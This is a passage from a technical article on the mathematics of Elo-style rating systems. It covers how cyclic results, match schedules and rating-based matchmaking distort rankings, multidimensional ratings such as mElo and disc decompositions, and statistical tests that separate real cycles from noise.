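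When ratings are very far apart, the average update moves them closer together, so it maps a large enough ball of ratings into itself. Because the update is also continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of ratings unchanged.

Only one set of ratings can match the win totals. Suppose two different sets both matched them, and take the agents whose ratings rise the most from the first set to the second. Their ratings rise relative to everyone outside their group and stay the same relative to each other. Since the schedule is connected, at least one of them plays an outsider, so its predicted total is higher under the second set. But its actual total is the same, so the two sets cannot both match it.

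The main theorem is that if the log-odds matrix is not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. The proof uses schedules without loops. In such a schedule, ratings can reproduce every played result exactly, and the rating gap between two agents is the sum of the log-odds along the only chain of opponents between them. When the matrix is not additive, at least one pair of agents can be connected by two chains with different sums, so a schedule built around one chain gives the pair a different rating gap from a schedule built around the other.

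In the three-agent table, leaving out one pair at a time produces three different winners. The ratings below average 1500:

| Pairs that play | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1647 | 1500 | 1353 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A | 1404 | 1622 | 1474 | B, C, A |
| A–B and C–A | 1526 | 1378 | 1596 | C, A, B |
| All three equally | 1523 | 1500 | 1477 | A, B, C |

All four rows have the same win rates, and more games would not reduce the differences between them. The gap between A and C changes by 365 points from the first row to the second, which is the sum of the log-odds around the loop (2.10) converted to Elo points.

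The schedule can change the order even if every pair plays. Suppose B and C play 100 games, and so do C and A. If A and B play 75 games, their ratings are equal, and if they play fewer, B ranks first.

Standard Elo gives every game the same K, so the schedule determines how much weight each pair gets. HodgeRank also depends on the schedule if each pair's weight is its number of games, but an analyst can choose other weights after the games are over.

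Hamilton and colleagues define a game's "Elotope" as the set of all final ratings that some connected schedule can produce. The Elotope is a single point for an additive game and grows with the cyclic component. They also propose an index of intransitivity, (1 + size of the cyclic component) / (1 + size of the rating component), which exceeds 1 when the cyclic component is larger. Their sizes count each pair twice, once in each direction, which gives an index of 1.80 for the three-agent table. The index depends on how strong the results are as well as how cyclic they are. A loop of 51% win rates scores 1.10 and a loop of 99% win rates scores 12.3, although both have a cyclic share of 100%.

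### When matchmaking follows the ratings

Many sites pair players whose current ratings are close, because evenly matched games are more interesting. The schedule and the ratings then depend on each other. The theorem about a unique fixed point assumes a constant schedule, so it no longer applies.

In the three-agent table, this kind of matchmaking can preserve whichever order came first. If the current order is A, B, C, the neighbours A and B play each other, as do B and C, and those games produce the same order again. The same happens with B, C, A and with C, A, B. All three orders are stable as long as the top and bottom agents meet less than a third as often as each pair of neighbours. Early luck can therefore decide the ranking, and a later lucky run can change it. Hamilton and colleagues cite an earlier observation that ratings may fail to converge when players are matched by their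 current ratings, and they attribute the problem to this dependence of matchmaking on ratings.

Players are often matched with opponents of similar rating. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, computed the correlation between the two opponents' ratings across the games in each of eight datasets. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.46 in StarCraft, 0.40 in online chess and 0.19 in professional tennis. The exception was a dataset of results between deck types in the card game Hearthstone, where the correlation was −0.07. Most of the chess games were between players less than 20 percentile points apart in the ranking.

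These correlations alone do not show that the ratings are wrong. If results are close to additive, every connected schedule gives nearly the same ratings. The three-agent table, with a cyclic share of 92%, is an extreme case and does not show how large the problem usually is. The schedule matters most for players who rarely meet, because there are few direct results to correct the rating gap that Elo infers from the chain of opponents between them.

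### Misranking without a cycle

Elo can also rank agents wrongly when the results contain no cycle and every pair plays equally often. In that case, its order is simply the order of average win rates. Tang and colleagues proved this for every schedule in which all agents face the same mix of opponents. For such a schedule, an agent's predicted average is

f(r_i) = Σ_j q_j σ(r_i − r_j)

where q_j is the share of games against opponent j. The function f is the same for every agent and rises with r_i, so a higher average win rate always goes with a higher rating. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves the same result for models tested on the same tasks. The identity is old: *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces it to Zermelo and relates it to the Borda count. Elo therefore shares the Borda count's weakness that an agent can beat all the others and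 still not rank first.

Xing gives a three-item example with log-odds of e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C. The pairwise favourites give the order A, B, C. But for small e, the fit ranks B first, with B rated 10e/3 above C and A rated 8e/3 above C. The log-odds around the loop sum to 5e, so the cyclic share is 25/81, or about 31%.

The example also holds at realistic win rates. With e = 0.4, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. On average, A wins 1.20 of its two games and B wins 1.28. Elo rates B 21 points above A and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

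In Xing's example, people compare three candidate answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds that they choose the better answer are the difference in value times a factor for how much attention people give to that difference. This factor is e for A against B, e/2 for A against C and 5e for B against C. People choose the better answer more often than not in every pair, but B's advantage over C is much easier to notice than A's advantage over either B or C. Bradley–Terry counts this visibility as quality and ranks B first, an error that more votes on the same pairs would not correct.

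Xing's example belongs to the family of three-player games that Bertrand and colleagues used to separate transitive from additive results. Player 1 beats both of the others at rate γ, and player 2 beats player 3 at rate δ. Bertrand and colleagues computed the ratings for many values of γ and δ and found a wide range in which Elo puts player 2 first. The order of win totals gives the exact boundary. Player 1 wins 2γ games out of two and player 2 wins 1 − γ + δ, so Elo puts player 2 first when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. HodgeRank does so when the log-odds of δ are more than three times those of γ:

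| Player 1 beats each of the others | Elo puts player 2 first if it beats player 3 more than | HodgeRank puts player 2 first if it beats player 3 more than |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% | 77% |
| 65% | 95% | 86% |
| 70% | never | 93% |

Elo never makes the mistake of ranking player 2 first once player 1 wins more than two thirds of its games, because player 2 can gain at most one win from each game against player 3. HodgeRank can still make this mistake because it uses log-odds, which have no such limit.

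Strong transitivity rules out these mistakes under an equal schedule. If the stronger of any two agents does at least as well against every third opponent, its average is at least as high. In Xing's example, A beats C less often than B does, so strong transitivity fails.

An unequal schedule can break even this guarantee. Tang and colleagues constructed a strongly transitive game with five players:

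| Win rate of | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Player 2 | | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Player 3 | | | 60% | 99% |
| Player 4 | | | | 51% |

Only four pairs play: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 5–3. These pairs form a chain with no loop, so the ratings fit all four results exactly. Player 3 plays only player 5 and is rated 4.60 above it. Player 2 is rated 0.89 above player 5, because it is 0.85 above player 4, which is almost level with player 5. These ratings predict that player 3 beats player 2 about 98% of the time, but the true rate is 40%.

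Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them 100 times to get 90% intervals for the ratings. The interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3, so the wrong order looks statistically certain. Resampling the same games keeps the same schedule, so such intervals measure only random error.

### Ratings as a summary against a stated pool

Hamilton and colleagues think that ratings lose their meaning if they depend on who played whom. But a rating may be meant only to summarize average results against a particular pool of opponents. Then putting B above A in Xing's example is not an error, because B does win more games against that pool. This argument is sound, but it requires a fixed pool and a known mix of opponents.

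*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) rates language models using votes from a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Each model's score is its rating in the Bradley–Terry fit that best predicts votes under a stated distribution of pairs, by default one in which every pair is equally likely. The site shows closely matched models more often, to separate them with fewer votes, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability of sampling that pair. Their standard errors remain valid for large samples even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

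In the three-agent table, suppose again that A–B and B–C play 100 games each and A–C plays only 10. Without a correction, A's rating is 1616. Counting each A–C game ten times brings it back to 1523, as under equal play. But the rating then depends heavily on those ten games, which carry a third of the total weight. A 40% win rate from ten games has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. If A and C had never played, weighting could not correct the rating, because there would be no A–C games to weight.

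The mix of opponents also has to stay the same for ratings from different dates to be comparable. Adding new agents changes everyone's average and can reverse the order of two existing agents, even if the results between those two stay the same. Adding copies of an existing agent can have the same effect.

Under these conditions, a plain average win rate gives the same order as the rating and is easier to understand. It also does not imply that the difference between two agents' numbers predicts their head-to-head results. A rating becomes more useful when pairs are missing, because it can estimate their results, but those estimates are reliable only if the results are close to additive.

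## How can a rating with several numbers represent cycles?

An obvious way to improve on one rating is to score each agent on several skills, such as attack, defence and endgame play, and to give each skill a weight. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this achieves nothing. If s_i1, s_i2, … are the skill scores of agent i and w_1, w_2, … are the weights, the predicted log-odds of i beating j are

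(w_1 s_i1 + w_2 s_i2 + …) − (w_1 s_j1 + w_2 s_j2 + …)

Each bracket is a single number that depends on only one agent. If we call these numbers r_i and r_j, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, so the log-odds around every loop still sum to zero, however many skills there are.

In rock-paper-scissors, how good a move is depends on the opponent's move. To represent this, a formula has to multiply one of an agent's numbers by one of its opponent's numbers.

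### Three points on a circle

The simplest such formula gives each agent two numbers, u and v, and predicts

log-odds of i over j = u_i v_j − v_i u_j

Swapping i and j flips the sign, as it must in a log-odds matrix. If we draw each agent as a point with coordinates (u, v), at distance d from the origin and at angle θ, the formula becomes

d_i × d_j × sin(θ_j − θ_i)

An agent is therefore the favourite against any agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and the underdog against any agent less than half a turn clockwise. Its advantage is largest at a quarter turn anticlockwise and falls to zero at half a turn.

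We can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing rock, scissors and paper, in that order, a third of a turn apart on a circle around the origin. If the radius is 1, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, a win rate of 70%. A radius of 2.3 raises the win rate to 99%. Balduzzi and colleagues draw a similar picture for four agents a quarter turn apart, where each beats the next and is even with the one opposite.

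Ordinary ratings are the special case where every agent has v = 1. The formula then reduces to u_i − u_j, and the agents lie on a straight line that does not pass through the origin. They are therefore all on one side of the origin, while the agents in a cycle surround it.

### Multidimensional Elo

Multidimensional Elo, or mElo, is Balduzzi and colleagues' rating system for results with cycles. It represents the rating component with an ordinary rating and approximates the cyclic component with products like the one above.

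One product can't reproduce every cyclic component, but a sum of several can. The Schur decomposition, a standard result about matrices, writes any antisymmetric matrix A as

A_ij = λ_1 (a_i b_j − b_i a_j) + λ_2 (a′_i b′_j − b′_i a′_j) + …

Here a, b, a′, b′ and so on are lists with one number per agent. The squares in each list sum to 1, and any two lists are orthogonal. The sizes λ are ordered from largest to smallest, and a matrix for n agents needs at most n/2 terms. The squared size of the matrix is proportional to λ_1² + λ_2² + …, so the first k terms give the best k-term approximation, and the remaining λ's measure how much it leaves out. Multiplying a and b by the square root of λ_1 gives the first u and v.

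With k products, the prediction is

p̂_ij = σ(r_i − r_j + Σ_m (u_im v_jm − v_im u_jm)), with m running from 1 to k

Balduzzi and colleagues call this mElo_2k, after the 2k numbers that each agent has in addition to its rating. Plain Elo has k = 0, and the simplest extension, mElo_2, exactly reproduces the three-agent table from the start. The ratings are 0.147, 0 and −0.147, and the agents are a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 0.90, which adds the missing 0.70 to each link of the cycle.

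The ratings must be subtracted first, because the Schur decomposition of the whole log-odds matrix does not necessarily include the rating component as one of its terms. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that this may make the approximation slightly worse, but it keeps each r_i easy to understand as a measure of average performance.

Like Elo, mElo can learn game by game. After a game between i and j, the rating r_i changes as before, u_i changes in proportion to (S − p̂) × v_j, and v_i changes in proportion to −(S − p̂) × u_j. The changes for j use i's numbers and have the opposite signs. Changes in u and v therefore scale with the opponent's v and u, unlike changes in an Elo rating, which have no such factor.

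The extra numbers add many free parameters, but fewer than one per number, because different choices of u and v can give the same predictions. For twenty agents, the ratings have 19 free parameters, and the first product adds 35. mElo_2 therefore uses 54 parameters to describe 190 results. Nine products are always enough to reproduce all 190.

### AlphaGo and Zen

Balduzzi and colleagues tried mElo_2 on the win rates among seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Two of the AlphaGo versions form the cycle with Zen mentioned earlier. One used a value network, which estimates who will win from a position, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves.

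| | Actual | Elo | mElo_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and mElo_2 picks the right one in all three. Over all eight programs, the size of the error matrix falls from 0.85 with Elo to 0.35 with mElo_2. If the matrix includes all 28 pairs, the typical error falls from 11 to 5 percentage points. The average logarithmic loss falls from 1.41 to 1.27.

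However, mElo_2 was almost certain to fit better than Elo, because for eight programs it has 18 free parameters and Elo has 7, with only 28 win rates to match. Balduzzi and colleagues report no tests on results held out of the fit, so their comparison shows that mElo_2 can represent this cycle but not that it would predict new pairings better.

### Does the extra term stay cyclic?

*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) calls the separate rating in mElo misleading, because nothing ensures that the sum of products is purely cyclic. The products can also represent part of the ranking, and then r_i no longer measures average performance.

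The definition from 2018 does contain a condition against this. It requires every list of u's and v's to be orthogonal to a list of ones, which means that each list sums to zero. The products then add nothing to any agent's total, because

Σ_j (u_i v_j − v_i u_j) = u_i Σ_j v_j − v_i Σ_j u_j = 0

The lists must also be orthogonal to the ratings. This is more than the separation needs, and sometimes it is impossible. With three agents, if two orthogonal lists each sum to zero, only ratings that are all equal can be orthogonal to both. The three-agent table has a cycle and unequal ratings, so it can't meet the full condition.

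Balduzzi and colleagues write that the game-by-game updates enforce orthogonality, but the code in their appendix has no step to enforce it. A single game can break the condition because it changes the sum of the u's in proportion to v_j − v_i, which is rarely zero. The guide therefore describes the published algorithm correctly, but not the model as Balduzzi and colleagues defined it.

The leak is easy to correct after fitting. For each product, let ū and v̄ be the averages of u and v over all agents. We subtract ū from every u_i and v̄ from every v_i, then use these reduced values to add v̄u_i − ūv_i to the rating of agent i. Every prediction stays the same, so the leak matters only to someone reading the ratings. After the correction, each list sums to zero and the ratings contain the whole rating component of the fitted matrix.

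### The disc decomposition

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and apply the Schur decomposition directly to the log-odds matrix. Each term of the form u_i v_j − v_i u_j, read as the log-odds of a game in its own right, is a disc game. They proved that a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, where fully cyclic means that one cycle passes through every agent. The test is whether the origin lies inside the convex hull of the agents' points, which is the shape that a rubber band would take if we stretched it around them. (If the origin lies exactly on the edge, moving the points slightly settles the matter.)

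When the origin is outside the hull, all the agents lie within half a turn of each other. In anticlockwise order, each agent beats all those after it, so their angles give a consistent ranking. When the origin is inside the hull, neighbouring agents are always less than half a turn apart, so each agent beats the next one anticlockwise, and the last beats the first.

"Fully cyclic" describes who is the favourite in each pair, and does not mean that the cyclic share is 100%.

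Bertrand and colleagues also proved that at most one term in the decomposition is transitive. In a transitive disc game, we can rotate the axes until every v is positive. If two terms were transitive, each would have an all-positive list of v's. The products of the lists' matching entries would then sum to more than zero, so the lists couldn't be orthogonal, as the decomposition requires.

When every v is positive, the two numbers have a natural reading. With s_i = u_i / v_i, the formula becomes

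log-odds of i over j = v_i v_j (s_i − s_j)

Bertrand and colleagues call s_i the agent's strength and v_i its consistency. The stronger agent is always the favourite, and the consistencies determine by how much. A more consistent agent beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. In their version that updates ratings after each game, an expected result raises a player's consistency and an upset lowers it, whether the player won or lost. If every consistency is 1, the strengths are ordinary log-odds ratings.

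This form can handle the example in which A beats both B and C 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and Elo wrongly ranks B first. Strengths of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with consistencies of 0.2, 2 and 1, reproduce all three win rates. Bertrand and colleagues tested their method on many games from this three-player family, and it always ranked the top two players correctly. This was to be expected, since one disc can fit any three-agent table exactly.

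### A transitive game built from two cyclic parts

Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if the largest term in its decomposition is transitive. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, show that this can go wrong. Their counterexample has five players in a strict order, each of whom beats everyone ranked lower:

| Win rate of | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 |
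|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 50.5% | 99.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Player 2 | | 50.5% | 50.5% | 99.5% |
| Player 3 | | | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| Player 4 | | | | 99.5% |

Measured in win-rate differences, this table splits into two cyclic terms. In the larger term, player 5 beats player 1 by 0.34, although player 5 actually loses to everyone. In the other term, player 1 beats player 5 by 0.35, so the two add up to the true difference of 0.01 in favour of player 1. A decomposition that minimizes squared error mainly fits the lopsided results, and here it fits them well with terms that get the close results wrong.

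Vadori and Savani describe such cases as rare. A milder failure can occur with only four players. In their second example, the game is transitive and its decomposition has a transitive term, but that term predicts the wrong favorite in one pair. Player 2 wins 53% of its games against player 3, while the term predicts about 40% and Elo predicts 35%. To find out whether results contain cycles, one therefore has to check them directly rather than rely on the type of the largest term.

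Vadori and Savani shrink the win-rate differences before computing Elo ratings, so that the ratings order players correctly in transitive games. They replace each difference x with tanh(βx)/β, which keeps its sign. As β grows, all the differences approach the same size, so each player's total depends only on how many opponents it beats. In a transitive game without ties, that number gives the correct order. They proved that the resulting ratings always have the right order once β is large enough.

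But getting this order makes the margins less accurate. In the four-player example, converting the ratings back to win rates gives player 1 a 100% chance of beating player 4, when the true rate is 73%, and a 57% chance of beating player 2, when the true rate is 94%.

Vadori and Savani use sign-rank to describe how complicated the pattern of favourites is, ignoring the margins. The rank of an antisymmetric matrix is twice the number of products needed to build it exactly. Its sign-rank is the lowest rank of any antisymmetric matrix with the same signs, so it is twice the number of products needed to get every favourite right. A transitive game without ties always has a sign-rank of two, because one rating per agent is enough to get every favourite right. Rock-paper-scissors also has a sign-rank of two, but because it is a cycle, its agents can't all have v = 1 as they can in a transitive game.

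The five-player game has a rank of four and a sign-rank of two, so one product can predict the favourite in all ten pairings, but reproducing the margins takes two products. Vadori and Savani exploited this gap by training a neural network first to find products with the right signs and then to find increasing functions that turn those products into the right margins.

### Cycles with a clear winner

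Several other models use the same product under different names. In one version of the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, each agent has a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. The model predicts the result by taking the product of i's blade with j's chest and subtracting the product of j's blade with i's chest. The General Preference Model, from Zhang and colleagues in 2025, applies the same product to answers written by language models. A network computes each answer's numbers from its text, so the model can score answers that nobody has compared before.

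Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that with two numbers per item and no separate rating, this model can't represent both a cycle and a candidate that beats everything in it. The points for the items in a cycle surround the origin, and they still do when another point is added. The game therefore stays fully cyclic, and the new candidate must lose to at least one item in the cycle. With four numbers per item, the model can represent such a candidate in some cases, but for any fixed number there is a cycle for which it can't.

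Adding a separate rating solves this problem. The winner gets a high rating and is placed at the origin, where its products with everyone else are zero. Huang and colleagues therefore add a rating to the General Preference Model, which gives it the same form as mElo. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge answers, they report improvements over both the rating alone and the products alone, including a gain of 1.23% with one small language model.

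As in mElo, the two parts are also hard to keep separate, because the products are purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues fix the length of each vector and assume that the vectors spread evenly in all directions, but don't require them to average to zero.

### Starting values, step sizes and missing games

These models are harder to fit than Elo. *A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* describes problems that come from multiplying the agents' numbers together. The guide simplifies mElo by leaving out the separate rating.

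Players in Elo can all start with the same rating, but equal starting values can cause problems in mElo. If all u's and v's start at zero, they stay there, because each update multiplies the error by the opponent's numbers. If they start at equal values other than zero, the updates stay in a single plane, so a model with several products can't do better than a model with one. The guide recommends independent random starting values, which avoid both problems but make the final ratings depend on chance.

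Updates can also shrink or explode. In the guide's two-player illustration, the players' vectors are at right angles and have the same short length x. When the favourite wins, x grows by a factor of about 1 + η/2, where η is the step size, and when the favourite loses, x shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η/2. One loss cancels slightly more than one win, so x goes to zero if the favourite's win rate is below

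log(2/(2 − η)) / log((2 + η)/(2 − η))

With η = 0.9, this threshold is 61.7%. A favourite who wins 60% of the games therefore ends up with a predicted win rate of 50%. A simulation in the guide confirmed this shrinkage. If the starting values make the wrong player the favourite, the prediction can approach 50% but never cross it.

Shrinkage on this scale needs very large steps. With a K of 16, η is 0.09 and the threshold is 51.1%, so only nearly even pairings would be affected. Vectors can also explode, because long vectors produce large steps, which can make the vectors even longer. To address both problems, the guide divides each step by the combined length of the two players' vectors. It also notes that small steps can avoid these loops when there are more than two players.

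Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the numbers uniquely. With one product, we can rotate all the points, or double every u and halve every v, without changing any prediction. Two analysts with the same data can therefore get different but equally correct vectors, so the guide advises comparing the predicted win rates instead.

This also weakens the reading of the two disc numbers as strength and consistency. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 88%, the strengths 2, 1 and 0 are not the only solution:

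| | Consistency of A, B, C | Strength of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First solution | 0.2, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Second solution | 0.1, 1.5, 1 | 4, 1.33, 0 |
| Third solution | 1.2, 7, 1 | 0.33, 0.29, 0 |

All three solutions give exactly the same win rates. The order of the strengths is always A, B, C, because it must match the favourites. But the gaps between the strengths differ, and A is less consistent than C in the first two solutions and more consistent in the third. We therefore need a further rule for choosing among the solutions before we can say that one player is more consistent than another.

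Models with products also need results from more pairs. Elo can rate twenty agents from 19 pairs that connect them all, while a single product without a rating needs at least 37 pairs and mElo_2 needs at least 54. Even when a chain of opponents connects two agents, the results may not determine the win rate between them. In the guide's example, four agents have played only in a square, each meeting two of the others. Many sets of vectors fit all four results exactly but give different predictions for the two pairs that have not met.

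The guide gives a way to check whether a dataset determines all the win rates. For a model with k products, the check starts with a group of 2k + 1 agents that have all played each other, with each agent in a pair having beaten the other at least once. It then adds the other agents one at a time, each only if its wins and losses against the group determine its vector. Passing is sufficient, but the guide leaves open whether it is necessary.

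### Do the extra numbers predict better?

When a table of win rates is nearly complete and accurate, ratings with several numbers usually predict its missing entries better than ratings with one. Bertrand and colleagues took win-rate tables from a public collection, most of them for game-playing programs, hid 20% of the entries and predicted them from the rest. On average, the disc decomposition had a smaller squared error than both Elo and mElo. The exceptions included two tables of pure noise, where using more numbers increased overfitting. More numbers also did not help in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

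Their comparison with mElo is unfair, however. The version they tested subtracts average win rates and fits the products to win-rate differences, whereas mElo works with log-odds. On an artificial game that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, Elo's error was almost zero, while this version's was about 5 percentage points. The real mElo includes Elo as a special case, so it could have matched Elo's result. On an equal mixture of a Bradley–Terry game and a cyclic game, one disc had an error of 18 points, hardly better than Elo's 19. That mixture is a rating plus one product, so mElo_2 could in principle reproduce it exactly.

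Vadori and Savani used this version of mElo in their tests. They measured how often each method picked the right favourite in nine games, with subsets of up to 100 players and three products per method. On average, Elo was right 84% of the time, mElo 94%, the disc decomposition 95% and their neural network 97%. But these figures include the 90% of entries that the methods were trained on, so they mostly measure fit to the training data.

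Real players produce far sparser data. When Bertrand and colleagues used tournament results for the strategy game StarCraft II, the second number per player caused serious overfitting. They added a penalty that pulls every consistency towards 1, which brings the model closer to Elo. The improvement over Elo was then smaller than on the tables of programs.

Tang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, predicting each game in eight datasets from the games played before it. They compared Elo with Glicko and TrueSkill, which also give each player one rating but track how uncertain it is. They also tested two richer models: Elo2k, which is a sum of four products with no separate rating, and a method that estimates the win rate of every pair separately. The score is the average negative log-probability of the actual result (lower is better), and always predicting 50% scores 0.6931.

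| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo | Better of Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Each pair separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (a board game) | 5,000 | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft II | 22,000 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
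| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Language models | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone decks | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Elo beats Elo2k on five datasets and loses to it on chess, Go and Hearthstone. (Tang and colleagues write that Elo does better on chess and Go, but their own figures show the opposite.) The best system with one rating per player beats Elo2k on every dataset except Hearthstone. On Hearthstone, Elo2k's improvement over always predicting 50% is two and a half times as large as Elo's.

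Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the loss into two parts. The first is the loss a model would have with the best fixed parameters, which is smaller for richer models. The second, called regret, is the extra loss from having to learn the parameters as results arrive. For Elo with suitable step sizes, the regret per game is at most proportional to √(players/games), even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Elo2k has no such guarantee because its fitting problem can have several local optima.

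Simulations by Tang and colleagues fit this account. In transitive games that were not additive, Elo did well with 1,000 players and 200 games each, while richer models could beat it with 100 players and 2,000 games each. When players' strengths changed over time and the schedule paired players of similar rating, Elo2k got much worse but Elo did not. On real datasets, Elo2k tended to have large regret until there were about a thousand times as many games as players. The team also made a dense Go dataset by keeping only players with at least 5,000 games, and Elo2k beat Elo on it.

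*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* hypothesizes instead that mElo has done badly because researchers have implemented it wrongly. The details of Elo2k only partly support this. Tang and colleagues used random starting values, so Elo2k avoided the problem of equal starts. They also chose step sizes separately for each dataset and decreased them over time, which should limit shrinking and exploding.

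Their starting values were small, though, between 0 and 0.1, and they did not scale the updates by the length of the vectors. With eight such numbers per player, the first game between two newcomers moves the predicted log-odds only about 1/37 as far as it would in Elo with the same step size. Larger steps can make up for this, but they also apply to established players, whose vectors are longer. Elo2k also has no separate rating, so it must learn even the plain ranking through its products. The 2018 mElo could learn the ranking as fast as Elo does and add cycles later.

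The good results on dense data fit both explanations, because a method that starts too slowly would also lose on sparse data and catch up on dense data. Telling the two apart would require running mElo with a rating and scaled updates on the sparse datasets, but the guide tests its corrections only in small simulations. In one simulation with three players, each of whom beats the next 80% of the time, the corrected method took about 1,000 games to settle, or about 670 per player. In six of Tang and colleagues' eight datasets, the average player has 201 games or fewer.

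## How can real cycles be told apart from noise?

A win rate measured over a finite number of games differs from the true rate by chance, and these errors almost never cancel around a loop, so even agents that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly will show a cyclic component in their results. If ten equally strong agents play ten games per pair, every true log-odds is zero, but the measured cyclic share will be around 80%.

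### How much of the share noise creates

Suppose that all pairs have played, that the agents are equal, and that the error in each log-odds has the same variance v. Such errors favour no direction, so on average each dimension of the table receives the same squared size, v. The cyclic component has (n−1)(n−2)/2 of the n(n−1)/2 dimensions, so its expected share is

(n − 2)/n = 1 − 2/n

If the results are pure noise, the expected cyclic share is 33% for three agents, 80% for ten, 90% for twenty and 98% for a hundred. Raw shares from populations of different sizes are therefore not comparable. A share of 85% is unremarkable for ten agents, but for a hundred it suggests that ratings explain something.

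The spurious share is smaller when the agents differ in strength. The log-odds of a win rate p measured over N games have a variance of about 1/(N × p(1−p)), which is 4/N near even odds and 11/N at a win rate of 90%. Take ten agents whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 Elo points. Over the 45 pairs, their squared rating differences add up to 25. With 100 games per pair, the variance is about 0.04, so noise adds 45 × 0.04 = 1.8 to the total, and 36 × 0.04 = 1.44 of this goes to the cyclic component. The spurious share is 1.44/26.8, or about 5%. With 1,000 games per pair, it is about 0.6%.

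| Games per pair | 10 agents, ratings spread by 0.5 | 10 agents, ratings spread by 0.1 | 100 agents, ratings spread by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 76% | 43% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 51% | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 12% | 0.8% |

Real cycles are hardest to tell apart from noise when agents are closely matched. At a spread of 0.1 (17 Elo points), even 1,000 games per pair leave a spurious share of 12%.

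A simple correction is to subtract the expected noise from both the cyclic component and the total before dividing. Suppose ten agents with 100 games per pair have a total squared size of 27 and a cyclic component of 2.7, so the raw share is 10%. The expected noise is 1.44 in the cyclic component and 1.8 in the total, so the corrected share is (2.7 − 1.44)/(27 − 1.8), or 5%. The corrected share can be negative when there is no real cyclic component, and it has random error of its own, so it does not replace a test.

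Adding agents does not lower the noise floor, v; only playing more games per pair does. Singh and Davidov proved, for contests with numerical scores, that the average squared cyclic component per pair approaches the true value plus v as the number of agents grows. But the average fluctuates less with more agents, so a smaller excess over v becomes detectable. Applying their formula to 100 games per pair shows that a test at the 5% level has an even chance of detecting a typical cyclic component of 0.11 per pair with ten agents, and of 0.04 with a hundred. For closely matched agents, components of these sizes change the win rate by about 3 points and 1 point.

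### Simulating the same schedule without cycles

The formula 1 − 2/n assumes that all pairs have played and that their errors are equally large. Real tables have missing pairs, uneven numbers of games and lopsided results. The parametric bootstrap deals with these by simulating results from the Bradley–Terry model and measuring them in exactly the same way as the real ones. Xing uses this procedure:

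1. Compute the cyclic share of the real results, after adding half a win and half a loss to each side's record in every pair.
2. Fit Bradley–Terry ratings to the real results by maximum likelihood.
3. For every pair that played, simulate the same number of games, using the win rate that the fitted ratings predict.
4. Compute the cyclic share of the simulated results, with the same correction and the same weights.
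5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 two thousand times. The p-value is the fraction of simulated shares that are at least as large as the real one.

A small p-value means that the Bradley–Terry model would rarely produce a cyclic share as large as the observed one by chance. Xing found a p-value of 0.008 for votes from Chatbot Arena.

But the share is a poor test statistic when agents are closely matched. Suppose ten equal agents have a true cyclic component with a squared size of 20v. This raises the expected squared size of the measured component from 36v to 56v, which noise alone exceeds less than 2% of the time. The share, though, rises only from 80% to 86%, which noise alone exceeds about a quarter of the time. The share is less sensitive because it also depends on the rating component, which is pure noise here.

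Step 2 adds a bias in the other direction. Noise spreads the fitted ratings out more than the true ones, so the simulated agents are too unequal and the simulated shares are too low. For ten agents with a spread of 0.1 and 10 games per pair, the simulated shares would average about 64% instead of 76%, and the test would find cycles too often. With a spread of 0.5 and 100 games per pair, the bias is negligible. It is safer to report the share as a description and to test the absolute size of what the ratings fail to explain.

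### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test compares how well two models explain the results. One is Bradley–Terry, and the other gives every pair its own win rate. If i has beaten j in w of N games, the pair contributes

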